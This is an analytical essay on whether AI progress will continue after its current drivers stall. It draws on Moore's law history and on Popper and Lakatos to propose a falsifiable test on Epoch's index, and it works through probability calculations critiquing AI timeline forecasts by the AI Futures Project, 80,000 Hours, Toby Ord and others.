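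Mollick traced how this happened and concluded that Moore's law is a series of laws that replaced one another. In 1965 it described the number of components on the chips with the lowest cost per component. By the early 1980s people were applying it to the density of memory chips, and later also to the speed of processors. People began calling the doubling time for that last period, about 26 months, "Moore's law" only after chips had followed it for some time.

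Mollick also found that Moore's 1975 chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore later explained that few products of those years came close to the limit of what manufacturers could make. Leaving them out made sense because he was plotting that limit. But Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with him, reprinted the chart in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining how Moore had chosen the chips. Readers therefore saw almost twenty years of uninterrupted growth. According to Mollick, the line would look much less regular with the missing chips included.

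The predicted rate can change as easily as the measure of progress. Sood and colleagues point out that doubling every 18 months produces a 100-fold gain in ten years, while doubling every year produces a gain of more than 1,000-fold. People have called both rates Moore's law, so any result between them can look like a successful prediction.

Measures sometimes have to change, as when METR's original tasks became too easy for the best models. Researchers can test the same models on the old and new versions before switching, to show how much of a change in the trend comes from the new measure.

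The third way to protect the expectation from being shown wrong is to call every gap temporary. Nobody can prove that the airspeed record, which has stood since 1976, will never be broken. Popper suggested accepting a new assumption only if it makes the theory rule out more than before. "Progress has paused for now" fails this test. "Progress has paused because chips are scarce, and will return to its old rate within a year of the next data centres opening" passes, because it adds a prediction that could turn out to be false.

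Moore's own forecasts were much easier to check than the law that bears his name. In 1975 he expected the yearly doubling to last about five more years and then slow to a doubling every two years. He allowed the five years because he knew that Intel was about to release larger versions of a new type of memory chip, which would have kept up the yearly doubling. But radiation from the packaging material corrupted the stored data, so Intel never sold the new versions and the slowdown came at once. Because Moore had given both a rate and a date, he could plot his forecast beside the actual numbers in his 1995 paper and explain the error.

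### Progressive or degenerating

In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, the philosopher Lakatos (1973) argued that Popper's standard was too harsh. Newton's theory of gravity couldn't properly explain the Moon's motion when he published it, and physicists were right to keep it anyway. Lakatos preferred to judge whole *research programmes*. Each has a hard core of ideas its supporters won't give up, surrounded by assumptions they are willing to change. Supporters of a progressive programme use it to predict facts nobody expected, while supporters of a degenerating one only adjust the assumptions to fit facts they already know.

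Lakatos's example of success was Edmond Halley, who used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet. Halley predicted the approximate year, not the minute as Lakatos claims, and an amateur astronomer saw the comet on Christmas Day 1758. His example of degeneration was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that revolution would come first in the most industrialised society, and in Lakatos's view they then invented an explanation for each failure. PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos* adds that a programme is theoretically progressive if it makes new predictions, and empirically progressive if some of them come true.

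The core of the expectation about AI is the belief that a successor will appear. Supporters can keep that belief while changing their views about which successor, when, and on what measure. Kurzweil made forecasts that could fail, so his version was theoretically progressive. But his dated forecast for brain-scale computing was wrong, and his argument that growth would soon make up for such errors shielded the theory from them. Aschenbrenner's version did better because he named roughly the right methods in advance. Most people who now cite the events of 2024 as support made no such prediction. The expectation as commonly stated is therefore closer to a degenerating programme, although Aschenbrenner's specific version had a real success.

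Lakatos would probably have allowed the expectation more time, since he thought a young programme might need decades before its predictions began to succeed. He also thought people could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to improve it. But like the weak form, his standard has no deadline. A government deciding what to do about AI in the next five years can't wait decades to learn whether the programme it relied on was progressing or degenerating.

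People who hold this expectation can reasonably decline to say what the next paradigm will be, since naming it is close to inventing it. They might still predict that 80% of stalls bring a prompt successor, just as an insurer can forecast roughly how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones.

The reply is correct, so failing to name a successor doesn't refute the expectation. But a base rate has to be a number drawn from a list of cases chosen without knowing the results, and that number can turn out to be wrong. If the 80% rate is right, one stall without a prompt successor is unremarkable, but three in a row would have a probability of less than 1%. Similarly, Popper argued that no series of results strictly contradicts a probability, so scientists have to decide in advance how large a departure they will treat as a refutation.

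A single case can still be evidence for one forecaster over another. If a believer thinks there is an 80% chance that a new paradigm will promptly follow the next stall, and a doubter thinks the chance is 30%, then the absence of a prompt successor is 3.5 times as likely on the doubter's view (70% against 20%). A prompt successor is about 2.7 times as likely on the believer's view (80% against 30%).

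Believers have difficulty justifying the 80% figure. Insurers have records of millions of houses, but AI has only one recent case, and people dispute whether it was a stall. Of the four clear stalls in the airspeed and nail records, only one was promptly followed by a successor. If the true rate were 80%, the chance of seeing one or none in four would be about 3%. Four cases that happened to have good data aren't enough to establish the rate, but a properly drawn sample with the same proportions would refute the 80% figure.

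### The opposite claim

"All exponentials eventually become sigmoids" is just as hard to refute. It sets no date by which a trend must flatten, so a trend still growing in 2100 wouldn't contradict it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that the slogan is technically true, since no process can grow forever. The slogan is also compatible with the weak form, because a new driver could follow each one that flattens.

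Many claims of a wall in AI progress also lack a date, and their supporters can respond to contrary evidence by placing the wall further away. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, recalls people saying that nothing better than GPT-4 would come. When o1 and o3 arrived, some of them set a new limit. Carlini, a computer security researcher who joined Anthropic soon after writing this, had made similar mistakes. Around 2021 he thought it obvious that models trained to predict the next token couldn't stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to commit to a specific one in advance, and to admit error if a model passes it.

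He also expected that if progress was going to be very rapid, somebody would show within a year or two how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. This was a weak test, because he thought recent work on reasoning models had already done almost exactly that. If progress was going to level off, he expected more models like GPT-4.5, with small improvements that later training did little to increase. This was a better test, and the results so far are evidence against a plateau, since the best scores on Epoch's index have kept rising.

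The most useful predictions that progress will stall give a number. In his 1995 paper, Moore wrote that he saw no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 microns, though he admitted that some engineers, himself included, had once said the same about one micron. Chipmakers went on to print features well below a tenth of a micron with lenses and ultraviolet light. The single sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data had a ceiling of a few hours, and new models passed it within months. Anyone could see that both predictions had failed, but the slogan that a new paradigm will arrive can't be checked in this way.

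### A test that either side could fail

To test the expectation fairly, believers and doubters would have to agree on the rules before they knew the result. One possible test would start on 1 January 2027 and use Epoch's index.

| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | The highest score of any released model, on the edition of the index in use at the start |
| Earlier rate | 14 points a year, the recent trend for reasoning models |
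| Existing methods | Pretraining, reasoning training, longer answers, and software tools built around the model |
| Stall | Over twelve months, models that use only existing methods raise the best score by less than 7 points |
| Strong form fails | The existing methods have stalled, and the best score of any model is more than 7 points below the earlier trend |
| Middle form fails | No new method restores growth of 14 points a year within three years of the start of the slow year |
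| What counts as new | A method outside the list that accounts for at least half of the renewed growth |
| No verdict | Developers moved their money away from existing methods before those methods slowed |

The strong form has a margin of 7 points, or half a year of progress, because the scores have errors of several points. The last rule excludes cases in which a better option drew money away from a driver that had not stalled. The rule about what counts as new is the hardest to apply. Outsiders would need developers to release, or at least test, versions of their models without the new method. Judges who hadn't seen the scores should decide whether a method was on the list.

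Suppose the best score is 170 at the start and the trend would take it to 184 a year later. If existing methods reach only 175 by then, they have stalled. If a model with a new method scored 180, the strong form would not yet be refuted, but if 175 were the best score of any kind, the strong form would be refuted that day. Under the middle form, growth would have until January 2030 to resume, and a further year of scores would show whether it had lasted.

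The same rules can test a doubter's prediction. The claim that language models will stall by the end of 2028 is wrong if the existing methods gain at least 7 points in every twelve-month period until then.

### Scoring 2023 to 2026

Nobody could have agreed to this test in 2023, because Epoch hadn't yet published its index. Any score for those years therefore benefits from hindsight, including in the choice of numbers. The existing methods for this period are pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning. Epoch estimates that the index rose 8.3 points a year before April 2024, so a stall is a gain of less than about 4 points in twelve months. The strong form uses the same margin of about 4 points.

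By these rules, the existing methods stalled well before newspapers reported trouble. The best score was 126.2 when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 126.5 nearly a year later. A trend starting from GPT-4 would have gained about 8 points by then, so the strong form failed in March 2024. The full version of o1 brought the best score back above that trend in December 2024, 21 months after GPT-4 and within the three years the middle form allows. But reasoning training may not have caused the recovery. Models without it gained 11 points in the year after March 2024, so the existing methods had also returned to their earlier rate.

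However, GPT-4 was an unusually large jump, so any trend that starts from it is likely to make the following year look bad. Epoch's fitted line for all non-reasoning models was at about 129.5 in March 2024. The best score was only 3 points below that line, so by this measure the strong form is not refuted.

The stall that people usually cite, in late 2024, doesn't appear on the index. Non-reasoning models gained those 11 points in the twelve months that ended with GPT-4.5, so there was no stalled driver for a new paradigm to replace. After that, OpenAI postponed larger pretraining runs in favour of reasoning training, so under the last rule a slowdown in pretraining wouldn't count for or against the expectation.

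OpenAI's pretraining, however, probably did stall as measured by log-perplexity. Its scores improved by an average of 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that rate, the gain of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years, so pretraining must have improved little between GPT-4 and February 2026. Log-perplexity doesn't capture the gains from reasoning training, so another measure is needed to tell whether overall progress continued.

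METR's time horizon grew faster from 2024 onwards, as would be expected if the strong form were true. But this trend combines the effects of all methods, so it can't establish that pretraining had stalled.

| Measure | Did existing methods stall? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, with the trend starting from GPT-4 | Yes, by March 2024 | Strong form fails; middle form passes if reasoning training gets the credit |
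| Epoch's index, with the line fitted to all non-reasoning models | Yes, by March 2024 | Strong form survives |
| Epoch's index, year to February 2025 | No | No test of either form |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity for pretraining, METR's horizon for overall progress | Probably, from 2023 to early 2026 | Strong form passes |
| METR's horizon alone | Impossible to tell | Overall growth sped up, but no test without separate evidence of a stall |

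A believer can defend the fourth row and a doubter the first without misstating a number, so they would have to choose the measure before the next stall. Epoch's index is the best candidate for now because Epoch can separate reasoning models from the rest, but the index leans towards mathematics and programming. If a successor mainly improved judgement, the index might hardly rise, and the test would then wrongly indicate that no successor had arrived.

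## How the expectation shortens AI timelines

Until a test like that has a result, anyone estimating when advanced AI will arrive has to guess how likely a successor is. Forecasters can make this guess without stating it or even noticing it. A simple calculation shows how much the guess can change their estimates.

### Two routes to one deadline

AI can reach a given level by a deadline in two ways. Either the current drivers last long enough, or they stall and a successor arrives in time to finish the job. Let c be the chance that the current drivers suffice, and q the chance that a successor arrives in time if they don't. Then

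P(advanced AI by the deadline) = c + (1 − c) × q

Suppose advanced AI is three years away at the present rate of progress and the deadline is in five years. The forecaster gives current drivers a 40% chance of lasting all three years. If they fail, they stop completely after 1.5 years, and a successor has to supply the remaining 1.5 years of progress. To meet the deadline, the successor must start by year 3.5, at most two years after the current drivers stop.

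| What she believes about the wait | Chance that it lasts two years or less | Chance of advanced AI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No successor will come | 0% | 40% |
| Lindy's law, with the last comparable advance nine years old | 18% | 51% |
| Lindy's law, with the last comparable advance two years old | 50% | 70% |
| The strong form is certain | 100% | 100% |

All four rows make the same assumption about the current drivers, so the range from 40% to 100% comes from beliefs about successors. Nine years is the age of the transformer, and two years is roughly the age of reasoning training. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that he expects a few months of confusion, which would also give the last row's result because it would use up only part of the two years available.

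A forecaster who finds Alexander's argument plausible but not certain can combine the rows. If she gives each of its four steps an 80% chance, the whole argument is about 41% likely. If she then uses Lindy's law with nine years for the other 59%, her total is 71%.

The date of the stall makes no difference in this example. If the drivers stopped after six months instead of 1.5 years, the successor would have to supply 2.5 years of progress and start by year 2.5, which again allows a wait of two years. The longest tolerable wait is the time until the deadline minus the years of progress still required. With a three-year deadline it is zero, so a successor helps only if it takes over immediately. With a ten-year deadline it is seven years, and the total rises to 66% under the nine-year version of Lindy's law. Forecasts of advanced AI very soon therefore depend mainly on the current drivers,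 while successors matter more to forecasts for the 2030s.

Allowing for successors also raises a forecast more when the forecaster doubts the current drivers. With the same five-year deadline and the nine-year version of Lindy's law, a forecaster who gives those drivers an 80% chance ends up at 84%, while one who gives them 10% ends up at 26%.

### How complete the stall is, and how large a successor it requires

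The example assumes that progress stops completely during a stall, which may be too pessimistic. If the old drivers kept a fraction f of their former pace, they would take 1.5/f years to supply the missing 1.5 years of progress. The deadline leaves 3.5 years, so they would finish in time without a successor if f were at least 43%.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* gives a reason to expect a pace above that level. Even if nobody finds a new way to scale and AI investment stops growing as a share of the economy, *effective compute* (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) would still grow 4.2-fold a year, or about tenfold every 1.6 years. Better algorithms would multiply it by about three each year, and better hardware by 1.4.

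For comparison, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* puts the recent growth of effective compute at about twelvefold a year. Benjamin Todd wrote this guide for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and updated it in October 2026. If ability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, growth of 4.2 times a year would preserve 58% of the recent pace:

ln 4.2 / ln 12 ≈ 0.58

At that rate AI would reach the target after about 4.1 years, inside the deadline, with no successor at all.

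This assumes that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year without the growth in computing power that researchers have had for their experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which investment in computing power also drives algorithmic progress. Because METR's time horizon and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of fourfold, progress would fall to about a quarter of its former pace:

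ln 1.4 / ln 4 ≈ 0.24

The remaining 1.5 years of progress would then take more than six years, so AI would miss the deadline without a successor. Slow progress during the wait would help a little by extending the longest tolerable wait from 2 years to 2.6. Under Lindy's law with nine years, the total would be 54% instead of 51%.

Much therefore depends on whether algorithms can keep improving when computing power doesn't. The model used by Whitfill and colleagues rules out AI that speeds up its own development through better software alone, but some forecasters with the shortest timelines expect this kind of speedup. Both estimates describe a stall caused by a shortage of computing power. Neither applies if progress stalls because each increase in effective compute yields a smaller improvement.

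The example may also be too optimistic in assuming that the successor matches the old driver's speed from the start. At half that speed, the successor would take three years to supply the last 1.5 years of progress, so the wait for it could last at most six months. The total under the nine-year version of Lindy's law would then fall to 43%.

The size of the change needed to restart progress matters even more. Todd writes that new drivers have recently appeared every one or two years, and more fundamental advances, such as deep learning or the transformer, about every ten years. If such advances arrive at random, once every T years on average, the chance of one within two years is 1 − e^(−2/T).

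| Advance required to restart progress | Average interval | Chance within two years | Chance of advanced AI within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new driver such as reasoning training | 1 year | 86% | 92% |
| A new driver such as reasoning training | 2 years | 63% | 78% |
| A fundamental advance such as the transformer | 10 years | 18% | 51% |

The frequent advances justify high confidence in a successor only if advances of that size would be enough, and they may not be. A stall that persists despite everything laboratories already do would suggest that the remaining problem is hard, such as learning a job from a few examples, which reasoning training might never have solved. A successor could therefore be less likely after a severe stall than the ordinary rate of new ideas implies.

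### How published forecasts treat a stall

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will exist. This is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts that date three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027 did, largely because the group expected AI to help less with research before full automation.

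Three months later, the forecasts moved part of the way back. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's revised tests and newer models had shown the horizon growing faster, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80%-reliability horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. With a constant four-month doubling time, the second change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

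In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The amount above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

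5 months × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The formula has no term for a stall, and a two-year pause at any point would move the date to spring 2030. Today's uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study's results, as roughly the minimum, and starting from that value would also move the date to spring 2030.

Kokotajlo also has little evidence for his doubling time. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later, which would imply a doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean. The group lengthened the doubling time to allow for the second model's unusual strength, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower.

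The AI Futures Project's full model does allow progress to slow down. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that it projects slower growth in computing power and human labour further into the future. The August update also lists AI's help with research, which speeds progress up. The update doesn't mention a period in which one method has run out and the next has yet to arrive.

A forecast that extends METR's time horizon trend doesn't model separate drivers of progress, so it can't account for one of them stalling. Ge and colleagues point out that METR's extrapolation can be read as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep sustaining exponential progress. They think this is reasonable because breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but they see no guarantee that this will continue. A trend fitted to a long period includes any delays that occurred in it, whereas one fitted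 only to the years since 2024 covers a period when a new driver had just arrived.

Todd's extrapolation uses that faster period. He assumes the best models can handle three-hour tasks with 80% reliability in September 2026, and expects them to handle month-long tasks in 2028. Going from three hours to a working month takes nearly six doublings, or about 23 months at four months each. If the doubling time returned to the seven months seen before 2024, models would reach month-long tasks in early 2030.

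He also makes the expectation explicit, writing that whenever one driver seemed about to run out, another took over and kept the trend "weirdly steady". He attributes this to researchers, who notice when returns shrink and start looking for something new. As long as computing power and research talent keep growing, he thinks they should keep finding new drivers, and he expects at least one by 2030.

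Todd's explanation of his own example weakens this argument. In 80,000 Hours' guide, he cites pretraining in 2024 as a driver about to run out, but elsewhere in the guide he says its growth slowed because more effective drivers had emerged, not because it had stopped working.

The other difficulty is his condition that computing power and talent keep growing. Todd expects both to run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. Chip factories depend on lithography machines from a single company, ASML, and he thinks these might limit growth in world chip production to 20% a year from 2029. Even with more efficient chips, computing power for AI would then grow by about 50% a year instead of three- to fivefold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, but because larger projects take longer to build and investors unsure of their returns will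 prefer to expand in steps. If either forecast is right, the search for successors will lose some support at about the time existing drivers weaken.

Todd does include slower growth in his forecast. He estimates that if computing power grew more slowly, progress that used to take two years would take three to five, which is 40–67% of the old pace. If growth in the research workforce also slowed sharply, it would take five to seven years, or 29–40% of the old pace. In the worked example, AI needs 43% of the old pace to meet the deadline without a successor, so it would probably meet it under the first slowdown but not the second.

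He gives very roughly a 40% chance to AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a later arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these estimates can easily change by 25 percentage points from day to day. The slowdown he describes is gradual, with no period of waiting for a new method.

Toby Ord is the most explicit about not knowing whether a successor will come. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he expected a little slowing that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought reinforcement learning had room for about two more tenfold increases, and that new data centres and spending on longer answers would also keep scores rising for a while. After that, he wrote, nobody knows whether new ideas will revive the existing kinds of scaling or create another.

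A reader asked Ord whether steady progress to the end of 2026 would show that a new S-curve had begun. Ord expected only mild slowing by then, so such progress would be only weak evidence against his forecast, and progress from 2027 onward will be a much better test.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He justifies this wide range by pointing to the lasting disagreement among experts, many of whom give wide ranges themselves. Kokotajlo, for example, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, but his median is 2030 and he gives a 10% chance that it arrives after 2050.

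Uncertainty about how long a successor will take is enough to produce this lopsided shape. In the worked example with the nine-year version of Lindy's law, the chance of advanced AI reaches 40% after three years and 50% after 4.8 years, but takes 48 years to reach 90%. So Ord's range allows for a long gap, even though he doesn't calculate one.

| Forecast | What happens when a known driver weakens | Whether it includes a wait for a successor |
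|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | Growth in computing power and labour slows, while help from AI speeds research up | The update mentions none |
| METR's trend, extended | Nothing, because the line doesn't separate drivers | Only through any delays in the past trend |
| 80,000 Hours, October 2026 | A new driver takes over, but progress slows gradually after about 2028 if AI can't overcome the limits | No |
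| Ord, 2026 | Progress slows noticeably from 2027, and new ideas may or may not come | Not separately, but the range is wide enough for one |

AI that does research might also sustain progress when computing power and staff stop growing. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published on 27 October, models this possibility. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the amount of research done. Technology improves at the rate

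dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets the scale. A λ below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and β represents ideas becoming harder to find as technology advances. Better AI increases R by doing a larger share of research tasks and by getting more research out of each unit of computing power.

Tadepalli shows that progress keeps accelerating only if AI's range of tasks and its efficiency both grow fast enough. If AI can do more tasks but is no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips is spread thinly across them. If it becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, the tasks left to people limit progress. He measures each improvement by how many times it doubles when the total research ever done doubles, and both numbers have to exceed 1. His estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. For efficiency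 it is only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of those in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains to 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

A forecaster shouldn't simply add this 49% to the chances above, because it isn't tied to any date. The model also leaves out limits on the computing power available for training and experiments, which are among the most likely causes of a stall. In the model, as in Kurzweil's equations for hardware, research produces progress continuously, so no method ever runs out before researchers have the next one. The simulations therefore don't show how long a stall caused by an exhausted method might last.

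### How forecasters can become too confident

A forecaster can count past replacements twice. The overall trend includes the gains from reasoning training, so extending it already assumes that replacements will keep coming as they did before. If she takes a probability from that trend and then raises it because "something new always turns up", she counts the same history again. In the worked example, suppose the overall trend gave her the correct total of 51%. If she mistook this for the chance that current drivers suffice and then added the successor route, she would get 60%. With the two-year version of Lindy's law, the same mistake would raise 70% to 85%.

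Todd's summary makes this mistake easy to make. He extrapolates recent benchmark results, then adds that new drivers could sustain or even accelerate progress. This is legitimate if the extrapolation covers only further progress from existing drivers, and he does argue separately that all four of the drivers he lists can continue until at least 2028. But the benchmark trends since 2024 already include gains from a new driver, so a reader who counts the next one entirely as extra progress on top of the trend will be too confident.

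Leaving out the gap has a larger effect. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, if the current drivers stall after 1.5 years, there is a 70% chance of a successor before the five-year deadline. Putting 70% into the formula gives a total of 82%. But a successor still has to supply 1.5 years of progress, so one that arrives in year 4 will finish too late. If the 70% is spread evenly over the 3.5 years after the stall, only 40% falls within the first two years, when a successor would arrive in time, and the correct total is 64%. A prediction such as Todd's "at least one new driver" by 2030 is therefore much weaker evidence about the state of AI in 2030 than it seems.

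Agreement between forecasts can also add false confidence. Kokotajlo was struck that the AI Futures Project's three methods "independently" gave nearly the same date, and this made him slightly more confident. The methods use different data, so their agreement gives some protection against a mistake in only one of them, such as choosing the wrong time horizon for an Automated Coder. But the group uses all three in one model, each to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. If effective compute grew more slowly than the model assumes, or stopped producing the expected gains, all three dates would be too early.

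If three forecasts each had a 30% chance of being badly early, the chance of all three being badly early would be under 3% if their errors were independent, but 30% if the errors all came from one shared assumption. The group also admits that its members may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first.

Kokotajlo finds further support in comparing AI 2027 with actual progress. The group estimates that progress has run at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and at 75% of that pace an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison is a useful check on the past, but any projection from it again assumes that progress will continue without a gap. Forecasts by different people can also share sources. Todd relies on METR's trend and cites the AI Futures Project, which uses the same trend, so their agreement is weaker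 evidence than if they had worked from separate sources.

Neither Todd nor the August update gives a separate probability for the route through a successor, so readers can't tell how much of Todd's 40% would remain if no new driver came. Publishing c and q separately would take little effort and would show this. It would also let people who disagree about successors find out whether they agree about everything else.

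### Forecasts that were too slow

Giving successors no weight is also a mistake. In the worked example, it means being certain that no new method will take over within two years of a stall, which nobody can justify after the surprises of the past decade. Even the cautious version of Lindy's law adds 11 percentage points. By the earlier estimates from Epoch's index, a forecaster who had counted only on non-reasoning models in 2024 would have expected AI in mid-2026 to be at least eight months, and possibly more than 15, behind where it was.

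The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This doesn't show that the experts gave too little weight to new paradigms, since they could have made the same error by underestimating existing methods.

Todd's record illustrates the difference. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. By his account, AI had saturated the test by September 2026. He believed in new drivers all along, and reasoning training was nearly a year old when he made the forecast. His forecast was probably too low because existing methods improved faster than he expected. 80,000 Hours also recalls Yann LeCun's 2022 claim that no amount of training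 on text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could predict this fairly consistently without any reasoning training.

Errors like these support raising c, the chance that current drivers suffice, more than they support raising q. In the worked example, under the nine-year version of Lindy's law, raising c from 40% to 50% lifts the total from 51% to 59%. A forecaster who raised q instead would be judging undiscovered methods by the success of known ones.

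Other forecasts have been too fast, including AI 2027, though its authors meant the scenario to illustrate an early arrival and not their median forecast. The model behind it gave December 2028 as the median date for a milestone slightly more demanding than the Automated Coder. Lifland moved his own forecast to 2030 to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify, and in August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He still adds time to the model's dates for the same reason, but less than before.

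His colleague Brendan Halstead makes a similar correction. With his inputs, the AI Futures Project's current model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%, which roughly doubles the chance that it arrives after January 2035. Neither he nor Lifland names a gap between drivers as the reason, but a general allowance for unknown problems covers that possibility among many others. All the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so regulation or a deliberate pause would push the dates back further.
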